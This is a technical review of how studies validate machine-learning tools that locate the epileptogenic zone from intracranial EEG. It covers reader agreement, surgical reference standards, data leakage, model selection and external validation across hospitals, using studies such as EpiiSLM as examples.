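A large advantage of the SOZ as a standard is that it exists for every implanted patient who has a seizure during the recording, including those who never have surgery. For this reason, Cox, Danoun and colleagues (2021) used it in *EEG source imaging concordance with intracranial EEG and epileptologist review* to test software that estimates where scalp EEG activity comes from. Surgeons did not operate on one of their 87 patients, whose SOZ was in the left insula, because the tissue served an essential function. The patient has been seizure-free for two years with continuous electrical stimulation there. That result supports the clinicians' marks, but a standard based on removed tissue would have excluded this patient.

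Clinicians differ in where they draw the seizure onset zone (SOZ). *Influences of electrode density on intracranial seizure localisation* (Chinedu-Eneh, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used seizures from ten patients whose electrode contacts were 4 to 5 mm apart. The researchers made a sparser copy of each recording by removing contacts until the spacing was 8 to 10 mm. Six epileptologists at one San Francisco hospital watched both versions in randomised order and outlined the SOZ on a picture of the patient's brain. Voltage traces would have revealed the number of contacts, so the researchers hid the electrodes and showed seizure activity as a moving heatmap. They did not tell the epileptologists that each seizure would appear twice.

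Cohen's kappa between readers averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.07 to 0.78 across pairs. Readers did not closely match their own readings either. Between the two versions of the same seizure, the average kappa for a single reader was 0.56, though some of that disagreement reflects the change in spacing.

Kappa corrects the agreement between two readers for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

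κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most of the brain lies outside any SOZ, so two readers will agree about most of it by chance. Suppose one reader marks H1, H2, H3 and A1 among the invented patient's 100 contacts, and another marks H1, H2, T5 and T6. They share only half their marks but agree on 96 contacts, two that both marked and 94 that neither did. If each had placed four marks at random, they would still have agreed on average on 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.3% of contacts. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.48. Chinedu-Eneh and colleagues compared pixels instead of contacts, but the example gives a sense of what their average kappa means.

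A tool trained to reproduce the first reader's marks perfectly would have a PPV of 100% against that reader and 50% against the second, and neither figure measures how much of the EZ it found. Pooling marks from several readers would average out their random errors, but the tool would still learn any habit they share, such as counting early spread as onset. For EpiiSLM, two neurologists agreed on the SOZ by consensus, which produces one label but doesn't show how much they initially disagreed.

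Readers' confidence does not help identify which labels to trust. In the San Francisco experiment, a reader's confidence had no significant relation to how well they agreed with the other readers, or to whether their outline touched the SOZ in the patient's clinical record.

The SOZ label also depends on how closely the electrode contacts are spaced. Readers outlined zones that were 25.4% larger, on average, when they saw the denser recording of the same seizure. In a simulation with a spherical SOZ of known size, Chinedu-Eneh and colleagues also found that contacts 5 mm apart recovered more of the true volume than contacts 10 mm apart. Two hospitals could therefore give a tool different SOZ labels for the same disease because their electrodes have different contact spacing.

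The six readers might have agreed more in ordinary practice, where epileptologists read traces instead of heatmaps and can consult the rest of the patient's file. But they all worked at the same hospital, and readers trained elsewhere might differ more. The experiment also included only two patients, out of ten, who had SEEG alone.

Agreement also depends on what readers have to decide. *Visual Features in Stereo-Electroencephalography to Predict Surgical Outcome* (2025) reports kappas of 0.63 for recognising gamma spikes (spikes accompanied by fast activity) and 0.65 for spikes just before a seizure. Readers seem to agree more easily on whether a waveform is present than on where a zone ends. A tool trained on such waveforms would have more consistent labels, but it would still need evidence that the waveforms mark tissue worth removing.

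### Removed tissue, and its overlap with the SOZ

If a patient becomes seizure-free, the surgeon must have removed or disconnected enough tissue. Removal therefore links contacts to the EZ in a way that an SOZ mark does not. But surgeons also remove tissue to reach a target, to follow an anatomical boundary or to leave a safety margin. One of the 30 Montreal patients studied by Ho and colleagues, a 26-year-old woman, had three SOZ contacts in the right orbitofrontal cortex. The surgeon removed 12 contacts, and she was still completely seizure-free after 29 months. Nobody can tell which of the 12 were in tissue that had to be removed. A tool trained to treat them all as epileptogenic may learn from nine contacts in healthy tissue.

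A model may also learn where surgeons usually operate. Nejedly, Hrtonova and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interictal multimodal features and graph neural networks for automated planning*, studied 80 patients in Brno and labelled each contact by whether clinicians had removed or heated the tissue there. Their full model used SEEG features, the distances between contacts and each contact's coordinates in a standard brain. It reached an AUC of 0.91 in the 31 patients with an Engel class I outcome.

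The researchers then trained a simple network on coordinates alone, without the recordings. It still reached an AUC of 0.83, the same as a network given only each contact's spike rate. Many of the patients had temporal lobe epilepsy, and a program can score well in such a group by flagging the hippocampus in everyone.

The two networks differed on a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average PPV over all cut-offs. The network using coordinates scored 0.27 and the one using spike rates scored 0.48, while a random ranking would score about 0.10. So the recordings did add information, but the AUC did not reflect it. Any study that scores a tool against removed tissue should also report how a coordinates-only program scores on the same patients.

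Using the overlap of the SOZ and the removed tissue avoids some obvious errors. It excludes T5, which the surgeon removed only because it was in the way, and SOZ contacts that turned out not to matter. In one Montreal patient with seizures from both temporal lobes, clinicians had marked 34 SOZ contacts. The surgeon removed the tissue at 16 of them, all on the left, and the patient was completely seizure-free after 25 months with the tissue at the other 18 still in place. A tool scored against the SOZ alone would have earned credit for flagging all 34.

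The overlap still depends on the readers, so it excludes any epileptogenic tissue they failed to mark. If a patient was cured because the resection happened to include an unmarked source, a tool's detection of that source would be scored as a false positive, even though these are the cases in which a tool could teach clinicians something. The overlap is also a smaller target, which is why the tool's PPV against it drops to 40% in the invented patient's table.

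### Validation by outcome

Specialists put considerable trust in surgical results. Ryvlin, Barba and colleagues (2024), in *Grading system for assessing the confidence in the epileptogenic zone*, asked 22 experts from 18 countries how confident they would be about the location of the epileptogenic zone in 42 theoretical cases. Their first answers varied widely, with an agreement score of 0.347 and substantial agreement on only 17% of the cases. After several rounds of voting, a majority gave high or very high confidence to an Engel class I surgical result, a sharply bounded zone on intracranial EEG, and a sharply bounded lesion on MRI. The agreed ratings give researchers a common scale for comparing studies, but the vote does not show that the ratings are correct.

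Validation by outcome tests a tool against the results of surgery. If the tool finds the epileptogenic zone (EZ), the zone it predicts should lie inside the resection in patients whose seizures stopped and outside it in patients whose seizures continued. This check doesn't require knowing which contacts were epileptogenic.

*Predicting Surgical Outcome in Drug-Resistant Epilepsy by Combining Interictal Biomarkers* (Partamian, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 62 children and young adults from two American hospitals, of whom 34 had an Engel class I outcome and 28 had a worse one. From five minutes of recording between seizures, software measured how often spikes and ripples occurred at each contact, how strong they were, and how far the contact lay from where they began. The researchers trained a random forest to tell removed contacts from the rest, using only patients with good outcomes.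 They tested it on patients it had not trained on and called the contacts it flagged the predicted zone. They predicted a good outcome if at least half of this zone lay within 10 mm of the resection.

| | Half or more of the predicted zone removed | Less than half removed |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome (34) | 30 | 4 |
| Poor outcome (28) | 9 | 19 |

The prediction was right for 49 of the 62 patients (79%), whereas predicting success for everyone would have been right for 55%. It correctly identified 30 of the 34 successful operations (88% sensitivity) and 19 of the 28 failed ones (68% specificity). With so few failed operations, the 95% confidence interval for specificity is wide, from roughly 49% to 82%. The full model did not do significantly better than the spike rate alone.

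The four cells provide different amounts of evidence about the tool. The tool must have flagged too much tissue in the four patients who did well although the surgeon left most of the predicted zone. The nine failures in which the surgeon removed most of the predicted zone are ambiguous, because the tool may have flagged the wrong place or there may have been a second source with no electrode in it. The 19 failures that the tool predicted are the easiest to get right by chance. Contacts flagged at random would fall mostly outside the resection in most patients, so a program that chose them this way would appear right about nearly every failed operation. It would also appear wrong about nearly every cure, which is why a high specificity means little without a high sensitivity.

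Partamian and colleagues found that the clinicians' seizure onset zone (SOZ) did not predict outcome in the same patients. This may be because surgeons plan operations around the SOZ. If they removed most of it in nearly everyone, the amount removed would differ little between successful and failed surgeries, and so would predict outcome poorly. The same would be true of a tool that surgeons had followed just as closely, so this result alone does not show that the tool is better.

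Nejedly and colleagues found a similar pattern in Brno. Their model's AUPRC was 0.69 in patients with good outcomes and 0.38 in the others. Its highest-scoring contact lay a median of 0 mm from the treated tissue in the first group and about 20 mm in the second. They suggest that the model may be identifying better targets in the patients whose surgery failed, but this is untested because nobody has operated on those targets.

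The gap arises partly for a simpler reason. In typical temporal lobe cases, the location is easier to guess and surgery is more likely to succeed. Even the coordinates-only network, which had no information about any patient's seizures, did better in patients with good outcomes, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.72. To show that a tool has found epileptogenic tissue, a researcher would need to compare cured and uncured patients with similar kinds of epilepsy and similar operations. The size of the resection also matters, since a larger one is more likely to contain both the tool's zone and the EZ.

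### Trusting only the negatives

Ho and colleagues try to avoid the question of which removed contacts mattered by building EpiiSLM around normal contacts, the unmarked ones that surgeons left in place in patients who did well. They argue that only these contacts have a certain label. In the invented patient's table, O3, O4 and O5 would count as normal under this rule. Of the five contacts that the tool flagged, only O3 would be a certain false alarm.

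H3 is a difficult case for this reasoning. The surgeon left it and she is seizure-free, so by definition it lies outside the EZ. But Ho and colleagues exclude contacts like H3 from the normal group, because many of them behave like epileptogenic contacts and most lie within the margin of error for matching scans. Excluding them is sensible, and it means accepting that tissue a patient can safely keep isn't always electrically healthy.

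Medication is one reason the two can differ. Patients usually keep taking antiseizure drugs after surgery. The drugs had failed before the operation, so the operation made the difference, but it may have left a weaker source that the drugs can now control. Engel class I includes a subclass, Id, for patients who have convulsions only when they stop their drugs, and EpiiSLM's training data include such a patient. He was 39, with seizures from both temporal lobes and 53 of his 114 contacts in the SOZ. The surgeon removed the tissue at seven contacts, all within the SOZ. The rule labels all 61 non-SOZ contacts as normal, although his brain can still produce seizures without medication.

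Ho and colleagues tested the model only on the ten patients in class Ia, who had no seizures at all after surgery, though patients in classes Ib to Id supplied about a third of the data for the supervised phase of training. Testing only on class Ia excludes the known failures, but patients in that class may still be taking medication, and the published patient table doesn't list who had stopped. A stricter test would use only patients who stayed seizure-free after stopping medication.

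Surgery can also stop seizures by cutting connections, leaving the abnormal tissue in place. The extreme case is hemispheric disconnection, in which surgeons isolate a diseased half of the brain without removing most of it. *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 children followed for at least two years. Three to four months after surgery, 11 had more epileptic discharges in the isolated hemisphere than before. One child who stayed free of visible seizures had electrical seizures there a year later.

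In another child, seizures returned after a year. An MRI showed that some nerve fibres still connected the two sides, and the seizures stopped after a second operation completed the disconnection. The diseased tissue was there throughout, but its connection to the rest of the brain appears to have changed.

The comparison with SEEG is loose because Cui and colleagues recorded from the scalp, and a focal resection cuts far fewer connections than the surgery they studied. Isolated cortex may also produce bursts of activity because it has lost its normal input, so the surgery may have caused some of the new discharges. Still, a smaller version of the same thing could happen after a temporal lobe resection. If seizures need both a hippocampal and an orbitofrontal region, removing either one would stop them, and the other would be labeled normal in the training data.

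Whether this makes the label wrong depends on how it is used. It is fair to say of such a contact that the patient did not need the tissue removed, given this operation and these drugs. EpiiSLM's training relies on the stronger claim that the contact shows what healthy cortex looks like. Errors in that claim would make the tool too tolerant of some epileptogenic signals, which could reduce its sensitivity. They are probably rare among the many contacts far from any suspected source, so the negatives remain the cleanest labels available. However, negatives can only expose false alarms and cannot confirm that a detection is correct.

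### When the clinicians' marks are also in the answer

Incorporation bias arises when information from the test under study also helps to determine the reference standard. EpiiSLM's full version receives the clinicians' seizure onset zone (SOZ) as an input. The surgeon also used the SOZ to plan the resection, and Ho and colleagues scored EpiiSLM against that resection, so a program that simply repeated the SOZ would score well.

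The researchers' main measure is a margin-tolerant positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged electrode contacts that lie within three contacts (about 10.5 mm) of the removed tissue. The margin allows for errors in matching scans and for contacts picking up nearby activity.

| What the prediction used | Margin-tolerant PPV |
|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.978 |
| All inputs except the SOZ | 0.933 |
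| All inputs except the SOZ and MRI findings | 0.905 |
| Recordings only, without the language model | 0.938 |
| Clinical information only, without the recordings' scores | 0.774 |
| The SOZ contacts themselves | 0.827 |

EpiiSLM keeps most of its performance without the seizure onset zone (SOZ), so it isn't just copying the clinicians. But the language model's advantage does seem to come from the clinicians. It raised the positive predictive value from 0.938 to 0.978 when given the SOZ and MRI findings, and without them it did slightly worse than the recordings alone. These figures come from ten patients, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance.

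Removing the SOZ from the inputs doesn't completely remove the bias. The language model still receives the type of epilepsy, such as "frontal lobe epilepsy", which clinicians determined partly from the same evidence. It also receives the electrode locations, and teams place more electrodes where they expect to find the source. The target still depends on the SOZ too, because the surgeon used it to plan the resection. A tool that correctly disagreed with the clinicians would therefore lose points if a larger-than-necessary resection had cured the patient's seizures.

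The margin also makes the tool look better. Without it, EpiiSLM's PPV is 0.777, compared with 0.718 for the SOZ contacts. That lead is much smaller than the one with the margin, which is the only lead Ho and colleagues report as statistically significant. In the invented patient, H3 would count as correct if it lay within three contacts of H2, and the PPV would rise from 60% to 80%, even though the surgeon spared H3 to protect her memory. A tool's advice could change an operation when it flags a contact just outside the planned cavity, and the margin counts that advice as correct without any evidence that removing the contact would help.

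### Tissue with no electrode in it

All of these standards label contacts or compare contacts with a resection, so none of them labels the space between electrodes. A contact responds mainly to activity within about 10 mm, but electrodes may be several centimetres apart. In the simulation by Chinedu-Eneh and colleagues, even contacts 1 mm apart along each electrode did not recover the full volume of the SOZ, because the gaps between electrodes remained.

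Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the invented patient's seizures come from the insula and only spread to the contacts that the clinicians marked. The tool still has a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 75% when scored against those marks, just as it would if the hippocampus were the source. A tool trained on such marks learns to reproduce the mistake, which raises its test score.

If the surgeon then removes her hippocampus and the seizures return, validation by outcome counts this as an error, because the surgeon removed most of the tool's zone and she was not cured. But it can't distinguish a bad tool from badly placed electrodes. It also can't be used for patients who never have surgery, who made up 34 of the 71 in the Barcelona series. The Brno study excluded patients with several or bilateral lesions unsuitable for surgery because it had no treated area to score them against. These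 are among the patients for whom a hospital would most want a second opinion, but a tool can have excellent published accuracy without having been tested on any of them.

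## Why does accuracy fall in patients and hospitals the tool has not seen?

Surgical teams use a localisation tool on patients whose SOZ is still in question, so a fair test must not give the software any information about the test patients' SOZ beforehand. Many published tests do not meet this standard. Their tools look accurate on patients whose data were partly used to develop the software, less accurate on new patients, and often less accurate still at another hospital.

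### How test data leak into training

Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a model during its development. With brain recordings, it often starts with how developers divide the data. One patient supplies about 100 contacts and thousands of time windows. If a developer shuffles all patients' contacts together and sets a quarter aside for testing, almost every patient will have contacts in both the training and test sets.

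The invented patient's SOZ includes H1, H2 and H3, three neighbouring contacts in the hippocampus. Contacts a few millimetres apart record much the same activity. If H1 and H3 are in the training set, labelled as SOZ, and H2 is in the test set, the model can classify H2 correctly just because it resembles the other two, without learning a general rule for telling epileptogenic tissue from healthy tissue. When her doctors run the tool before surgery, the training set contains none of her contacts with labels, so the model can't rely on that resemblance.

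Splitting by time window makes the test easier still. Windows recorded close together share slow drifts, fluctuations in electrode impedance and background brain state (*Best Practices in EEG Analysis*, 2026). Two windows from H1 a minute apart also have the same label.

A model can raise its AUC by recognising patients, even if it cannot tell one patient's contacts apart. Suppose 40 of patient A's 100 contacts are in the SOZ, but only 4 of patient B's 100. A program identifies the patient and scores every contact of A at 0.40 and every contact of B at 0.04. These scores are useless within each patient because all the contacts tie. But if a researcher pools all 200 contacts, there are 44 × 156 = 6,864 pairs of one SOZ contact and one other contact. The SOZ contact scores higher in 3,840 pairs and ties in 2,784. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (3,840 + 1,392) / 6,864, or 0.76.

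The remedy is to split the data by person. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a dataset of 30 people and 20 EEG-like segments from each. An ordinary ten-fold test holds out 60 segments at a time, usually drawn from all 30 people. A leave-one-person-out test holds out all 20 segments from one person, and only this test estimates how well the model will do on someone new.

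Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 networks on scalp EEG to compare five ways of splitting the data. The tasks were detecting Parkinson's disease, detecting dementia, and identifying which fist a person was moving or imagining moving. They conclude that researchers should split by person unless the software will be calibrated on its eventual user, as some brain–computer interfaces are. They also cite a review that found only 27% of 63 deep-learning studies of EEG clearly avoided leakage between people.

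Information from test patients can leak into a model even when no patient is in both the training and test sets. This can happen when a developer uses data from all the patients to decide which features or channels to keep, and only then divides the patients into the two sets. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* advises making these choices separately within each training set.

### The same recordings, split three ways

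Pilet, Beardsley and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting seizure onset zones from interictal intracranial EEG using functional connectivity*, measured the effect directly in intracranial recordings. They studied 26 adults at one centre in Wisconsin, all completely seizure-free for at least two years after surgery. Nearly all the electrodes were grids and strips on the surface of the brain, with contacts 10 mm apart, and three patients also had depth electrodes. The researchers used 30 minutes of waking activity from each patient, recorded at least an hour away from any seizure. The recordings covered 2,176 contacts, and clinicians had marked 344 of them as seizure onset zone (SOZ).

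They computed 45 numbers for each contact. Four described the rate and size of spikes and high-frequency oscillations, and nine described the signal's power in different frequency bands. The other 32 described how strongly the contact was connected to the rest, based on whether two signals rose and fell in strength together or whether their phases stayed aligned. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, learned to separate SOZ contacts from the others. The researchers tested it in three ways: splitting the contacts at random into four groups, splitting the patients into four groups, and leaving out one patient at a time.

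| Features | AUC, contacts split at random | AUC, patients split into four groups | AUC, one patient left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 connectivity measures based on signal strength | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 16 connectivity measures based on phase | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 4 spike and oscillation measures | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the classifier lost about half of its apparent advantage over chance when it was tested on new patients. The spike and oscillation measures, which many tools rely on, fell to chance level.

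Pilet and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the small cohort and the choice of features, and they acknowledge that the random split let the classifier learn spatial information specific to each patient. Both explanations are plausible. The AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.73 when the number of training patients went from 19 or 20 to 25, as expected if more patients help, although the two tests also pool contacts differently. Adding patients would not make the 0.91 applicable to surgical practice, because that figure describes a tool that already has labels for most of the patient's contacts, which no surgical team will have.

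Even 0.73 may be slightly off. The researchers chose the support vector machine from six methods because it did best when contacts were split at random. That choice used every patient's data, which could have inflated the result. It also favoured a method that exploits similarities within a patient well, so another method might have done better on new patients. The new patients also closely resembled the training patients. They all came from the same hospital, had the same kind of electrodes and were cured, and 19 of the 26 had surgery on the temporal lobe alone.

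### How common the problem is

Broti, Iwasaki and Ono reviewed 28 studies that used machine learning to find the seizure onset zone (SOZ) in intracranial EEG. About two thirds of the studies in their tables had fewer than 20 patients. They found that studies with fewer patients generally reported higher accuracy and sensitivity, and that cross-validation by patient, which tests a model on patients left out of its training, consistently gave lower figures than other cross-validation. They criticize six of the 17 supervised studies for not evaluating by patient. One of those six reported 94% accuracy with 58 patients, while another study in the review reported 73% with 82 patients.

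Leakage is only one reason small studies look better. Results from a handful of patients vary widely by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish the good ones. The review also compares studies that use different features, labels and kinds of recording, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from the data split.

*Application of machine learning approaches to predict seizure-onset zones* (Bangash, Bercu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies with 352 patients. All 15 were retrospective, and some used MRI or scalp recordings. The reviewers rated only two as having a low risk of bias in patient selection, and 12 relied on private data that outsiders can't easily re-split. One study used a public collection of recordings from five people with temporal lobe epilepsy. Randomly splitting those recordings would almost certainly put the same five people in both the training and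 test sets.

A task force of the International League Against Epilepsy examined the narrower question of whether measures of connectivity between electrode contacts help to predict seizure freedom in adults. In *Intracranial electroencephalographic connectivity analysis to localize epileptogenic networks*, Sinha, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a modest but consistent gain over standard clinical methods and called for larger samples, standard reporting and shared data on individual patients. A modest gain is more consistent with the patient-wise columns of the Wisconsin table than with accuracies above 90%.

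### What carries over from one patient to the next

Before the Wisconsin comparison, researchers used a public dataset of 55 patients to test which patterns hold across time and which hold across people. They computed 34 features from two-second windows and trained decision trees to separate the contacts in treated tissue from the rest. Within a single patient, the trees reached an average AUC of 0.97 on recordings made between seizures and 0.91 on recordings of seizures. The AUC fell to 0.60 when the researchers trained on a patient's recordings between seizures and tested on the same patient's seizures, and to 0.63 when they trained on seizures and tested on recordings between seizures.

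The drop is striking because the classifier had been trained on the correct labels for the same contacts it was tested on. Part of the drop may come from how the data were prepared, since the researchers expressed the seizure data as a change from the moments before onset but did not do this for the interictal data. Still, very little of what separated the two groups of contacts in one brain state helped separate them in the other.

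When tested on patients it had not been trained on, the classifier did better than chance but worse than when it was trained and tested on the same patient. On new patients, it did better with seizure recordings than with interictal ones. Patients whose interictal recordings resembled other people's also tended to have typical seizures (a correlation of 0.73). A tool may therefore fail on the same unusual patients whether the team gives it seizure or interictal recordings.

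Some of the variation between patients is a matter of scale, which software can correct. Suppose fast activity in one patient averages 10 units across all contacts, with a standard deviation of 2, and an SOZ contact measures 16. In another patient the average is 20, with a standard deviation of 4. Any cut-off low enough to catch the first patient's SOZ contact would flag most of the second patient's healthy ones. Subtracting each patient's average and dividing by the standard deviation puts the SOZ contact at +3 and a typical contact in either patient at 0:

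relative value = (contact's value − mean of the patient's contacts) / standard deviation of the patient's contacts

In *DREChanNet*, Gong, Yan and colleagues (2026) added this step to eight existing methods and tested them on 256 recorded seizures from 80 seizure-free patients. They kept each patient's data together and used separate patients to set the cut-offs. Macro-F1 rose in all eight methods, by an average of nine percentage points. (F1 combines PPV and sensitivity in one number, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for epileptogenic contacts and for all other contacts.) In a separate test on interictal recordings from 124 patients, a similar correction raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.81.

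The team's own network, DREChanNet, reached a macro-F1 of 64% and an AUC of 0.77. Without the patient-relative step, its macro-F1 was 49%, but its AUC was still 0.75. For this network, then, the step mostly made a single cut-off work better across patients and hardly improved the ranking of contacts. For a simpler classifier it improved both, raising the AUC from 0.69 to 0.74.

The correction needs no labels, so a hospital can apply it to a new patient immediately. However, it compares each contact with the patient's average, which depends on where the surgeon placed the contacts. If most of them lie in abnormal tissue, the average will be abnormal too, and epileptogenic contacts will stand out less.

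### Choosing a model on the patients who grade it

Ho and colleagues kept the labels of each test patient out of EpiiSLM's training, yet its AUC of 0.939 is far above the 0.7 to 0.8 that Pilet and Gong found in new patients. Some of the gap may be a real advantage from training on 73 days of recordings. The targets also differ, because Ho and colleagues scored EpiiSLM against removed tissue in cured patients. Part of the gap probably also comes from how they chose the model.

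They compared four network designs for reading the recordings, which scored 0.938, 0.821, 0.710 and 0.452 on the main measure, a PPV that counts near misses as correct. They also compared four language models, which scored 0.978, 0.935, 0.923 and 0.837. They tested each stage of sleep and wakefulness and kept deep sleep, which scored best. All these scores come from the same ten seizure-free patients as the headline figure of 0.978.

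The design that scores best in such a comparison looks better than it is. Suppose four designs each have a true PPV of 0.80, and results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.30. An average over ten patients then has a standard error of 0.30 / √10, or about 0.095. The best of four independent scores will on average be about 1.03 standard errors above the true value, or roughly 0.90. In practice, all the designs are tested on the same ten patients, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, about 0.07 if half the variance is shared. Each further round of choices can increase the inflation.

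Picking the best of several candidates can't account for everything. The runner-up among the language models still scored well above the clinicians' SOZ, at 0.827 on the same measure, and earlier research had already pointed to deep sleep as the most informative state. Selection matters more for the strict PPV, which allows no margin for near misses. On that measure, the full model led the SOZ by only 0.059, and the SOZ figure didn't benefit from selection. The 95% confidence interval for the model's 0.777 runs from 0.489 to 0.936.

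EpiiSLM's median strict PPV was 0.944, against 0.667 for the SOZ, so its lead was large in a typical patient. But it did badly in a few patients, which made its results more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.353 against 0.260. A surgeon would want to know beforehand which patients those are, and can't learn that from an average over ten people.

Nested cross-validation avoids this kind of optimism. For ten patients it would go as follows:

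1. Set patient 1 aside.
2. Compare all the designs on the other nine, leaving each of them out in turn.
3. Train the winning design on the nine and score patient 1 once.
4. Repeat with each of the other patients set aside.

In nested cross-validation, a patient's data do not influence the choice of the model design that is tested on that patient. Del Pup and colleagues found this approach more reliable than the usual one, which tended to favour larger models that had overfitted to the validation data. Many developers use a model's score on held-out patients to decide when to stop training and then report that same score, a leak that nesting also prevents.

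The language model's training text is a less familiar possible source of leakage. Two earlier studies had described the Montreal patients, including their operations, and the training text might have included those descriptions. Ho and colleagues checked by giving MedGemma each patient's published details and asking which operation the patient had undergone. It did not reproduce the operation for any of the 30 patients. This is reassuring, although a text can influence a model that can't reproduce it.

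### A second hospital

External validation means testing on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. It removes most of the leaks described so far and exposes the tool to real differences between hospitals. Hospitals use different amplifiers, sampling rates and electrodes, and mains electricity adds noise at 60 Hz in Montreal and 50 Hz in Brno. Hospitals also label the SOZ differently. In a survey of 321 experts from 39 countries, which Gong and colleagues cite, 56% defined the SOZ by seizure onset alone, while 42% included tissue that the seizure reaches early. A tool trained under one definition will score lower under the other, even if its analysis of the signal is perfect.

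These tools usually perform worse in a second group of patients. Bangash and colleagues describe an MRI-based tool for children that found 92% of SOZ regions in patients with a visible lesion, and 64% in a separate validation group. In children without a visible lesion, the figure fell from 91% to 56%. An EEG program developed on 34 patients in Baltimore detected seizures with an AUC of 0.895 in that group and 0.813 in 15 younger patients in Wisconsin. It identified the correct hemisphere and lobe in 59% of the first group and 53% of the second.

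Gong and colleagues trained DREChanNet on three data sources at a time and tested it on the fourth. The AUC averaged 0.74, slightly below the 0.77 for new patients from sources used in training. It ranged from 0.81 in a public collection from several American centres to 0.67 at a hospital in Lanzhou. Clinicians there had marked 38% of contacts as epileptogenic, compared with 16% to 18% in the other sources. That may reflect different patients, a broader definition of epileptogenic tissue or more tightly targeted electrodes, and the AUC doesn't show which.

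For EpiiSLM, Ho and colleagues used data from 17 patients at St Anne's University Hospital in Brno and scored the seven who were completely seizure-free. They tested only the part of the system that reads the recordings, not the language model. Because some of the seven had no deep-sleep recordings, they used a lighter stage of sleep, which in Montreal had lowered the PPV from 0.938 to 0.833. They also tightened one of the rules that shorten the list of contacts, reducing the permitted drop between electrodes from 0.2 to 0.05. The recordings available for scoring were about a quarter as long as those in Montreal. All the PPVs below count near misses as correct.

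| Test patients | Unlabelled recordings in training | Labelled patients in training | Mean PPV | Median PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in Montreal | 30 Montreal patients | 14 from Montreal | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| 7 in Brno | 30 Montreal patients | 15 from Montreal | 0.567 | 0.571 |
| 7 in Brno | 17 Brno patients | 9 from Brno | 0.643 | 1.000 |
| 7 in Brno | All 47 patients | 15 from Montreal, 9 from Brno | 0.857 | 1.000 |

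By the usual definition, only the 0.567 result is an external validation, because it is the only Brno result from a model trained without Brno data. The abstract instead gives 0.857 as the result on an external dataset. At 0.567, on average more than two in five flagged contacts lay outside even the widened target. The lighter sleep stage probably accounts for some of the fall. The rest could come from shorter recordings, different equipment, different patients or an overestimate in the Montreal figure.

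Ho and colleagues say performance recovered to 0.857 because they adapted the model to the new hospital's recordings, and they emphasise that this stage needs no labels. But they also trained the 0.857 model on the labels of nine other Brno patients, all with Engel class I outcomes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each change. This matters to a hospital that has plenty of recordings but few patients with known outcomes.

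With only seven patients, one result can also change the average a lot. The mean of 0.857 has an interval of 0.429 to 1.000. The mean, median and quartiles are consistent only with six patients scoring 1 and one scoring 0. In the patient who scored 0, every contact the tool flagged was in the wrong place. If a second patient had also scored 0, the mean would have been 0.714. The comparison with the clinicians' SOZ covers only the Montreal patients, so whether the tool would have beaten the clinicians in Brno is unknown.

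### A fixed model or a procedure

When a developer freezes a model and sends it to ten hospitals, all ten test the same model, so their results can be combined. The best-performing version of EpiiSLM, however, is retrained for each new patient with that patient's unlabelled recording added. At a new hospital, the team also trains it on labels from local patients. The model that scored 0.857 in Brno will therefore never run anywhere else, and a third hospital would end up with a third model.

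Retraining on a patient's own unlabelled recording is legitimate, because the recording exists before the operation and a real team could do the same. In Montreal it made little difference (0.938, against 0.927 without it). But the test then evaluates a training procedure rather than a fixed model. The Brno result is evidence for a procedure that takes a large set of recordings from one hospital, adds the new hospital's recordings and its labelled successes, and trains again. Nested cross-validation also evaluates a procedure, since the winning design can differ from one round to the next and the final score applies to the whole process of choosing and training.

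Validating a procedure depends on the number of hospitals as well as the number of patients. EpiiSLM's procedure has been transferred once, to a hospital whose clinicians co-wrote the paper. The confidence interval reflects variation among that hospital's seven patients, but not variation between hospitals. The sleep stage and the list-shortening rule also changed between the two hospitals. A stricter test would fix the sleep stage, the cut-offs, the minimum recording length and the number of labelled local patients in advance, then apply the whole procedure unchanged at several new hospitals.

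Patient-relative scoring is a compromise between the two. It adapts to each patient but uses the same formula and trained weights everywhere, so results from different hospitals are still for the same tool.

A hospital that retrains a tool must keep some of its own patients out of training to check the result, and it is unlikely to have many. If the retrained tool succeeded in all seven of seven local patients, its failure rate could still be as high as 35% at the usual 95% level. With 30 successes out of 30, that limit drops to about 10%. Seven of Brno's 17 patients were completely seizure-free, so a hospital with similar results would need more than 70 implanted and operated patients to find 30 for testing, in addition to those it needs for training.

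## How many false positives can surgery tolerate?

The share of flagged contacts that are false positives depends largely on the tool's specificity and on how rare epileptogenic contacts are. Suppose 10 of a patient's 100 contacts are epileptogenic. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags nine of them, but it also flags nine of the 90 healthy contacts, so half of the flagged contacts are false positives. If specificity rises to 98%, the number of false positives falls to about 1.8 and the PPV rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

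The general formula uses prevalence, the share of contacts that are epileptogenic:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence varies widely between patients. Among the 30 Montreal patients, Ho and colleagues list one with 3 SOZ contacts out of 100 and another with 53 out of 114. The tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of 22% in the first and 89% in the second. At 90% sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 99.1% for four fifths of the invented patient's flagged contacts to be correct. That allows less than one false flag among the 96 contacts outside her SOZ. EpiiSLM's mean specificity was 98.2%.

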